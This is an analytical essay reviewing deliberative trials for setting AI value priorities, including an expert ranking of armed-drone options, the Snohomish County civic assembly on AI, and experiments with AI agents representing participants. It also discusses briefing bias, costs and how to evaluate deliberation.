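In the scenario, an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. Participants ranked five things the drone could do next, along with the option that none of them was acceptable.

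| Option | What the drone does | Rank before discussion | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| E | Also identifies the people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
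| D | Also identifies the people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| F | None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online sessions. They came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation. Two of them filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable sets of rankings.

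Both times, the experts ranked every option that left the attack to a person above the two that didn't. They put human control ahead of speed even though they had listed a late response to a threat among the disadvantages. Only C and D swapped places between the two rankings. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the evidence for this is thin. When asked, most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that some changed it unconsciously. But people may also rank two options they dislike differently the second time for no particular reason, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. If the scores for C and D were close, one person could have caused the swap.

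Before the discussion, the group preferred the drone without face recognition, whether or not it had to ask permission. Afterwards, they still preferred the drone without it when a person would decide, but preferred the drone with it when the drone would attack by itself. If the swap was real, the group may have come to think that identifying people is worth the loss of privacy only when nobody will check the target.

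The discussion revealed more than the rankings did. Military staff took "99% confidence" as a sign that the system was more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain and that the figure made the system harder to understand. These participants could have ranked D differently while holding the same values, because they disagreed about what the number meant. An agency that had collected only the rankings would have mistaken their disagreement for a value conflict.

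The design also limited what participants could say. In the original method, the group helps formulate the options, but here the researchers fixed them in advance, so nobody could propose a sixth action for the drone. Participants picked relevant values from a list of 16 and afterwards named several that were missing, including distinction, necessity and precaution. All three are principles of the law of war that the paper discusses as relevant to such weapons. The researchers combined the rankings after the sessions ended, so participants couldn't discuss how the group's order had changed.

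Only experts took part, and Verdiesen and Dignum accept that other people might rank the options differently. Someone who lives beside that road has a stake in how sure the drone must be before it attacks. The two researchers also concede that a session like this won't bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding of the arguments, although participants did learn more about each other's views. No weapon or policy changed as a result. The next stage of the research was to turn the values into requirements that people could monitor.

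### Priorities that users set as they go

All three trials tried to settle priorities before a system went into use. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that this can't be enough, because people often discover what they value only when a system does something that feels wrong. Their workshops asked how users would like to shape an AI system's behaviour while using it.

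The study was small, with 12 participants from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. All of them used language models to help with research, and the researchers recruited them through their own academic networks. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation, noting what they had wanted, what went wrong and what they did about it. Each then joined one of four workshops, which lasted about three hours, to work out which values had been at risk and design ways to respond. Picture cards and a set of interface parts, such as buttons and sliders, helped them think beyond the obvious solution of typing a better prompt.

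Participants seldom described the problems as ethical violations. They talked about surprising responses, tasks that went wrong and breaches of social expectations, and only then identified values such as research integrity or sustainability. Asking people "how important is integrity to you?" in a consultation might not have uncovered these experiences, whereas a diary gives people something concrete to reason from. Diaries could also work for the caseworkers and jobseekers who deal with the Swedish employment tool.

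Some participants wanted to adjust the model's behaviour or understand it better, and imagined using maps and sliders to do so. Others saw deliberately not using the model as a response in its own right. Delgado and colleagues found that few participatory projects let people rule out AI.

The workshops produced design ideas, but nobody has shown that a slider would improve anyone's research. Arzberger and colleagues mainly analyzed the diaries and designs, and did not systematically code the discussion transcripts. The study therefore shows more about what people made than about how they argued or whether they changed their minds.

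Individual control also has limits. A researcher who prefers cautious answers to fast ones can set a slider to suit herself. But if a welfare office gave its caseworkers a slider between speed and explanation, each would be setting a priority for people who had no say in it. Two jobseekers with the same record might then be treated differently because their caseworkers had different preferences. Some participants did consider collective responsibility for how models behave, as well as individual control, and shared tools designed for that purpose would suit public services better.

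### A county asks its residents

The most recent of these exercises took place in Snohomish County, Washington, a county of more than 870,000 people in the Seattle metropolitan area. Journalists had found that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a civic assembly, another name for a mini-public, on how the county should use AI. Council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, championed it together.

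Civic Genius, a non-profit that ran the assembly, sent out 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand through social services to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers recruited 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a later event about the assembly, states that 40 people deliberated, but that figure includes people who dropped out. Members received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026.

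The members heard from academics, lawyers and people from AI companies, as well as a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get through to an automated emergency line. Then they wrote proposals and stuck comments on each other's. On the last weekend they voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed.

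KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of where members disagreed:

| Conflict | What members debated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency against openness | Whether staff should disclose that AI helped answer an email, or not use it for emails at all | They recommended disclosure |
| Efficiency against human control | Whether AI might replace people in decisions such as how to handle an emergency call | They recommended that humans always make the final decision |
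| Usefulness against accuracy | Whether to stop using a system when its error rate passes 15%, or nearer 5% | They recommended regular audits, with riskier systems on a different timetable |
| Savings against jobs | Whether AI may replace a whole department or type of job | A proposal against this got 79% and failed |
| Services against the environment | Whether to discuss the effects of data centres | Facilitators called it off topic, but agreed to add an appendix |

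The first two results are real value priorities. If a person has to make every final decision, the county gives up some of the time that AI could save. Another recommendation, with over 95% support, would have an employee check any algorithmic decision that harms a resident and would give the resident the right to appeal it. That would also take staff time.

The debate over error rates shows how hard it is to set a numerical limit. In 1,000 decisions, a limit of 15% allows 150 mistakes and a limit of 5% allows 50. But one limit for every system makes little sense, because 50 clumsy translations of a leaflet do much less harm than 50 mishandled emergency calls. Linking audits to each system's risk is a better approach, although the audit recommendation includes no error limit. Members also proposed a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would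 classify the systems by risk and could set error limits later.

The only proposal with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only when it is the best solution, considering the size of the problem, efficiency, accuracy and accountability. The proposal lists several values without ranking them, so an official could use it to justify almost any purchase. The 80% threshold favours bland wording, as Polis's consensus scores do.

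A high threshold also lets a small minority block a proposal, as happened with the one on jobs. If all 29 members voted, its 79% support came from 23 people, so six were enough to block it and one more vote would have carried it. The county remains as free to replace a whole department as it was before. The assembly partly made up for this by listing proposals with majority support separately in its report, as having "broad support", so the council can still see that most members wanted this protection.

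Some members wanted more time for environmental concerns. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, called the facilitators "very dismissive" of these concerns, and she and a few others wrote the environmental appendix in their own time. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. That is a fair reason to keep a debate about national energy policy short, but a county controls which AI services it buys and could make their energy use one of its criteria.

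The other complaint was that no county employees spoke to the assembly. Members learned from a list that the county already used AI for jobs such as reading licence plates and helping emergency operators decide what to ask. One member asked why they had been invited if the decisions had already been made. With no staff there, members couldn't ask how often these tools went wrong. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, but the county's spokesperson said the executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Staff could have given evidence and then left, as witnesses do in a trial.

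### How the county responded

According to KNKX, Snohomish County Council members planned to take the civic assembly's recommendations seriously and consider adopting them into law. Assembly members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. Within a week, the council had recognised their work, as reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026).

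Recognition is easy to give, and the council promised no particular result. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Mead says the council probably won't be able to adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the recommendations away. He also admits that most elected officials, himself included, don't know how government staff use AI. Some assembly members doubted that the council would take them seriously. The assembly reached L1 on the Democracy Levels scale because its role was only advisory. If the council had to answer each recommendation in writing, residents could see how much their advice had influenced its decisions.

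Youngblood told Barrett and Greene that different groups within the assembly had come up with similar ideas, which suggested to her that the ideas would appeal widely. But all the groups had heard the same speakers, which could also explain the overlap. (Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive was one of those speakers.) An outside evaluation might settle such questions. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America as the evaluator, but FIDE was also to advise on the design, so it would be partly judging its own work.

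### Which trials changed something

| Trial | Who weighed the values | What they produced | Effect on a system or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries | 36 members of the public | Votes on imaginary systems | Contributed to a regulator's guidance |
| WeBuildAI | Four groups involved in a food charity | An algorithm for allocating donations | A fairer allocation in a test on past donations |
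| Autonomous weapon | 14 experts, 12 with usable rankings | Two rankings and a list of values | None |
| Co-construction workshops | 12 people who use language models for research | Ideas for interfaces | None |
| Snohomish assembly | 29 residents | 35 recommendations | Recognised by the council, which has still to decide what to adopt |

WeBuildAI came closest to changing a system, probably because the researchers built the algorithm and the charity had a clear decision for it to make. Participants' priorities went directly into the calculation, without an official having to interpret a report first. Snohomish could affect far more people, but its recommendations have to pass a council vote and then be accepted by the executive that runs the county's software. The juries had an easier route because a body that was already writing guidance had helped to commission them.

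No trial followed people after a real system began using the new priorities, so nobody knows whether stroke patients do better when a hospital follows the jurors' advice, or whether Snohomish residents will use a right of appeal. None of the trials both gave outsiders a formal way to challenge the result and recorded what happened when they used it. Contestability is therefore the least tested of the three demands on an open procedure.

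The trials also did not measure what deliberation added, because none had a comparison group that answered the same questions without it. An assembly like Snohomish's could easily add one, because the organisers already have a list of people who volunteered but were not selected. They could ask a balanced sample of these people to vote on the same 50 or so proposals without attending the three weekends. If the sample voted much as the assembly did, the county could have learned nearly as much from a survey. If the sample split more evenly on the proposals about emails, jobs and error rates, the difference would be a fair estimate of the discussions' effect.

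## What makes these procedures hard to run?

### Time and money

Assemblies are slow and can be expensive. Snohomish County took a year to go from the council's vote to a finished report, though the discussion took about 40 hours. Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on cutting emissions, met over six weekends in the first half of 2020. Its *Budget* lists £120,000 from the House of Commons and £200,000 from each of two foundations, or £520,000 in total.

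Irish citizens' assemblies have cost more. Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* reports that an assembly on drug use, which met six times, cost €1.6 million. Kildare Nationalist's article of the same title puts the cost of a 99-person assembly on gender equality at over €1.5 million, or about €15,000 per member. Local assemblies can cost much less. *Frequently asked questions*, by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, estimates that recruiting and rewarding about 50 people for 32 hours costs £20,000 to £30,000, though that is only part of the budget.

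A large AI company could easily afford these sums, but it would struggle with the delay. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and, according to the news site iClarified, had reached Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 September 2026. If a panel had begun assessing the first model on its release and kept to Snohomish's timetable, its report would still have been three months away at that point.

The documents that set a model's priorities can change quickly. OpenAI published versions of its Model Spec in February, April, September, October and December 2025, so an assembly that takes a year could not keep up with every revision. A panel's advice will last longer if it concerns a priority rather than a particular model or draft. For example, a hospital could apply the advice "accept up to two points less accuracy for an explanation doctors can check" to next year's models, while "buy the explainable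 model" would be out of date as soon as a new model arrived.

New AI abilities create conflicts that no earlier panel considered. A standing panel could consider them without recruiting again, and the permanent oversight board that Snohomish's members proposed might do this if the county creates it. Companies' faster methods have so far saved time mostly by leaving out the discussion.

### Who controls the briefing

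Most participants know little about AI when they arrive, so they depend on what the organisers tell them. If only the developer has tested a system, the briefing will rely mostly on the developer's figures, even if someone else writes it.

A briefing can be accurate and still favour one side. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time and an explainable one 94%. A developer that prefers the opaque model can write that the explainable one "makes 20% more mistakes", since its error rate is 6% instead of 5%. A critic can write that it is "one percentage point less accurate". Both descriptions are correct, but they may lead people to vote differently.

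Hearing from more speakers doesn't necessarily give a panel better evidence. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat sources that depend on one another as independent, which makes people overconfident. If three experts all cite the same test by the developer, a panel may think it has heard three independent confirmations.

The usual remedy is to keep whoever pays for an assembly from running it. The two foundations that helped fund Climate Assembly UK had no say over its design. Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) reports the Irish prime minister saying that citizens' assemblies operate independently of the government, although his department gives them administrative support. This separation limits a funder's influence over the agenda, but it doesn't make the funder share evidence it has withheld. Keeping the funder's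 staff away can even leave members with less evidence, as it did in Snohomish.

Organisers could do better by paying outsiders to test the system, letting participants choose some of the speakers, and giving each important figure in both forms. It is hard to say how much difference this would make, because neither the English juries nor the Snohomish assembly gave different briefings to different groups, so their votes can't show how much the briefing affected the result.

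### Turning a principle into a measurement

After a panel agrees on a principle, engineers have to turn it into something they can measure or train a model to do. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, shows how much this step leaves undecided. Reber helps direct Democratic Commons, a French-led research project on using AI in public participation. He takes the principle that everyone's contribution deserves equal consideration and works out what to check when an AI system does each of five jobs in a debate.

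| The AI system's job | Question about ideas | Question about people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating | Is it harsher on some ideas? | Does it discriminate against some groups? |
| Translating | Does it alter some ideas? | Does it translate some groups or languages worse? |
| Summarising | Does it give some ideas more space? | Does it give some groups more space? |
| Helping people write | Does it change some ideas more than others? | Does it reword some groups more than others? |
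| Facilitating | Does it intervene more on some ideas? | Does it favour some groups? |

Even one cell of this table can be measured in several ways. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on a welfare tool, 900 asking for faster decisions and 100 for better explanations, and an AI system has 500 words to summarise the comments. If equal consideration means equal weight for each person, speed gets 450 words and explanation gets 50. If it means equal space for each idea, each gets 250. An engineer who picks one of these formulas decides how much protection a minority view gets, though the panel may have thought that agreeing on the principle had settled the question.

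Privacy is just as open to interpretation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had participants divide a budget among four privacy aims: consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, and letting people own their data and be paid for it. A company that buys large amounts of data from willing sellers does well on consent and ownership but badly on collecting less.

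Public statements are edited before they become training instructions, and the instructions raise the same problem. For example, "respect privacy" can reasonably be read as "choose the response that uses the least personal information" or as "choose the response that uses personal information only with permission". If a user gives a chatbot permission to use her medical history and asks for travel advice, the first instruction favours a general answer, while the second allows a tailored one.

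Reber's remedy is to write down each step from principle to indicator to question, so that people can see where an interpretation came in. His project has not yet applied the indicators to their intended uses, so there are no results. Another remedy is to take the measures back to the participants. The asthma modellers did this with their plan to count prescriptions, and dropped the plan as a result. An AI team could show the panel two candidate measures, along with a few cases where they give different results, and ask which one it meant.

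### Conflicts between employees and employers

The people who put a priority into practice usually work to a deadline. If checking a model's explanations takes two weeks and the release is on Friday, the team may skip the check without anyone having decided to make explainability a lower priority.

*An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports on three online workshops held in 2021 with 19 people who worked with AI in fields such as cybersecurity, media and health care. Many participants described pressure to put speed ahead of quality, and most of them disliked it because it led to faulty products. One said the pressure was especially bad for junior developers, whose employers expect them to do the work and stay out of its politics.

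Two participants had left jobs over their values. One thought the company had built its business "on top of the ignorance of our customers". The other had objected to flawed research and gave up after trying for about six months to get the employer to improve it. Several others were less troubled and treated the law as the main test of what their company should do. One argued firmly that protecting vulnerable users was not a technology company's job.

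Ryan and colleagues recruited the 19 participants through personal contacts, 15 of them were men, and the workshops took place before ChatGPT came out. For these reasons, the workshops can't show how common such conflicts are now. There was also little earlier research. A search returned 441 publications, but only 17 were relevant, and only one of those focused on tension between employees' values and their organisations.

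Employee protests sometimes change a company's decisions. In 2018 about 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against developing AI for the Pentagon, and Google halted the contract. A similar number signed a letter protesting the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Google maintains that she resigned.) Ryan and colleagues write that the company ignored this second letter, even though 4,000 people from outside the company or its research staff also signed it. The number of employees who signed therefore doesn't alone explain the different outcomes.

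Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice such disputes. One participant said the importance of transparency in his field was "very dependent on who the client is". Competition gives developers another reason to hurry. Two developers might each accept a three-month delay for public deliberation if the other waited too, but fear losing customers by waiting alone. A shared obligation, such as Frazier's purchasing rule, would reduce that fear. The workshops are only indirect evidence that competition creates this pressure, because participants described pressure from managers and didn't trace it to particular competitors.

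Ryan and colleagues recommend, but did not test, ethics training, internal ethics officers and committees, independent ombudsmen, and organisations that support whistleblowers. An internal officer is easy to reach but depends on the company for a salary, so an employee with a serious complaint would also need someone outside the company to go to.

They also warn employees against simply following their own consciences, because an engineer may rank values differently from the people the system will affect. An open procedure could use what the engineer knows without letting her decide alone. For example, she could add an objection to the decision record under a pseudonym, and the company would have to answer it before releasing the system.

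### A model with no single public

Snohomish could draw lots among its residents, but there is no comparable list of people for a chatbot with users in most countries. Those users also disagree about values as well as policy. In 2023 vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic participation project, ran online deliberations on AI and counted a statement as having firm consensus if at least 70% of voters agreed with it.

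| Subject | Statements | Firm consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a global agenda for AI | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| How AI should vary between regions and cultures | 51 | 2 (4%) |

The comparison is rough because a group of young people wrote the second set of statements, which may have been more pointed. Still, it suggests that people can agree on what the world should discuss about AI but disagree about how much a model should adapt to each place.

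Some priorities, such as how a chatbot handles religious jokes, can differ by country. Separate priorities don't work for risks that cross borders, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in one country endangers people in all the others.

Language is a further obstacle. For *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) held five workshops with 35 people from civic organisations in a European project. They found four persistent difficulties: scale, including everyone, reaching a shared understanding, and making the process and its results clear. Scale was difficult partly because the European Union has 24 official languages. Organisers often avoid the language problem by keeping the process small. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 people from the French-speaking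 part of Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals in November 2025.

The Citizens' Track on AI aims to connect local discussions to international decisions. Its organisers published a white paper on 6 July 2026, as the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the plan combines community assemblies, participation in global forums, and "docking points" between the two. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, describes a docking point as a space where those in charge hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations around the world.

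The campaign has support but no formal power. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (2026) lists twelve co-organisers for a session at the UN's Geneva offices. In September the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A docking point would at most require officials to listen, which is L1 on the Democracy Levels scale. Davies's call for leaders to commit to the idea suggests they have not yet done so.

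The organisers also have to decide whether every community should discuss the same questions. The answers can only be combined if the questions are the same, but then whoever writes them sets the agenda for every community. A sensible compromise would be a few common questions, with time for each assembly to add its own.

Someone also has to read the recommendations. If every population the size of Snohomish County's held an assembly that made 35 recommendations, there would be about 330,000 worldwide.

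### AI support and AI stand-ins

Enríquez and colleagues think AI can make deliberation possible at this scale. They note that even well-funded polls and assemblies seldom include more than a few hundred people. Much of the money goes to staff, such as the facilitators who read and sort contributions. A language model could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of comments and keep discussion civil, while people still do the arguing and deciding. Each extra participant would add only a small computing cost.

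Anthis and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, go further and let AI agents argue on people's behalf. Their process has three steps:

1. An agent interviews a person about a topic, such as AI and privacy.
2. It joins a text discussion with agents that represent other people. Each sends one message per round under an alias.
3. A separate AI system drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

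The researchers recruited 746 Americans through an online platform. Each person took part in three processes in random order, and each process ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Agent as representative | Gave an interview, then let an agent argue with the other four | 6.9 |
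| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Participants didn't discuss anything with other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with an assembly. When asked to imagine the comparison, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion with other people.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process, where agents gained 0.26 standard deviations over the single AI and direct discussion gained 0.38. On the scale in the table, the gains were 0.33 and 0.57, so agents closed 58% of the gap. In ratings people gave during the process, agents closed only 40%. People preferred agents to a single AI on every measure, but how close agents came to direct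 discussion depends on the measure.

The evidence that agents matched the people they represented is also limited. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, but people may not notice when their agent leaves out an argument they would have made. A stricter test would compare participants' own answers to the other agents' objections with the answers their agents gave.

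Simulations revealed another weakness, which is that people gained little from being represented. In 6,000 discussions between agents that represented invented people, the researchers measured how closely the final budget matched the one each person wanted. For example, someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each priority has a match of 80, because 20 points of the budget would have to move to produce the split they want. The average match was 75 with the budget from the person's own group and 69 with budgets from groups where the person had no agent, a difference of about 6 points.

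An agent's style made a large difference by comparison. By the study's estimates, telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 gained about 3.4 points, and making it fully uncooperative instead of fully cooperative gained about 3. Stating the person's preferred figures gained 2.5, and exaggerating them gained no more. In a similar experiment with models from several companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. So someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could get more say than a neighbour with equally good reasons. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns but have not tested this.

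The agents also agreed too easily on wording. In another 1,000 simulated discussions, they wrote rules for groups of AI agents working together, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. The simulated people judged that their own group's policy contained the rule they most wanted 90% of the time, but that another group's policy also contained it 69% of the time. The researchers switched to budgets to force real choices, but this brought back the briefing problem, because they chose the four priorities that could be funded. For cybersecurity, people could fund defences, liability, standards or protective tools, but not a delay in releasing a dangerous model.

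Enríquez and colleagues would object to delegation even if the agents were accurate. They argue that AI should support active citizenship, not replace it, because people have to take part themselves to change their minds, gain empathy and justify their views to one another. The experiment gives their argument modest support. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. But no group repeated the budget without either process, so some of each change may have had nothing to do with the process.

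Anthis and colleagues also want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, so the two papers are closer than they look. They differ on whether a person's absence from the discussion defeats its purpose. If a developer only wants to know which of 50 possible rules will divide people, agents could find out cheaply. But if the result is supposed to bind people because they have heard the reasons for it, an agent cannot hear those reasons for them. A developer could use agents to find the disputed rules, then ask human panels to decide those. Participants should also be able to read what their agent said and withdraw it before it counts.

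Tools meant to support decisions also influence them, as AI mediators do when they draft a group's statement. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to underrepresent minority views in summaries. If a summary leaves out an argument, the people who read it can't weigh that argument when they vote. Reber's questions about ideas and groups are a good way to check for such omissions.

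### Telling a good run from a bad one

High satisfaction doesn't show that people deliberated well, because they may prefer agreement and flattery to a hard argument. Reber proposes 19 indicators that look at the process instead, grouped under participation, pluralism, responsibility, deliberation, and agreement or disagreement. Here are six of them, with evidence that a panel could collect and ways the evidence could mislead:

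| What to check | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do people justify their claims? | The share of claims in the argument log with a reason attached | A bad reason counts as much as a good one |
| Do positions change? | Private votes before and after | A one-sided briefing also changes votes |
| Has the panel identified all the positions? | A list that participants check and add to | It omits people who never came |
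| Do people respond to each other? | The share of objections that got an answer | An evasive reply may count as an answer |
| Do participants accept the agreement or disagreement as legitimate? | A private question before the result is known | People may be too polite to complain |
| Is the group accountable to the authorities and the public? | Published reasons, and replies to questions from outside | The group may answer only easy questions |

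No single indicator is enough to show whether a panel deliberated well. Suppose 30 of one panel's 40 members switch to the developer's preferred option after hearing only the developer's speakers. On a second panel, six members change their votes, four in one direction and two in the other, and each can name the argument that persuaded them. The second panel shows better signs of deliberation, even though far fewer members changed position. A panel where nobody changes position may also have deliberated well, if its members discover that they had meant different things by "99% confidence".

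Reber also thinks equal consideration matters more than equal speaking time, because some people need longer than others to make a point. A facilitator who gives everyone exactly five minutes could still leave an applicant's objection unanswered.

Reber doesn't say how high a panel must score to pass, so organisers should set their own standards before the first meeting, such as a written answer to at least 90% of objections. If they waited until afterwards, they could pick standards the panel had already met. They should also ask someone outside the project to judge the transcripts.
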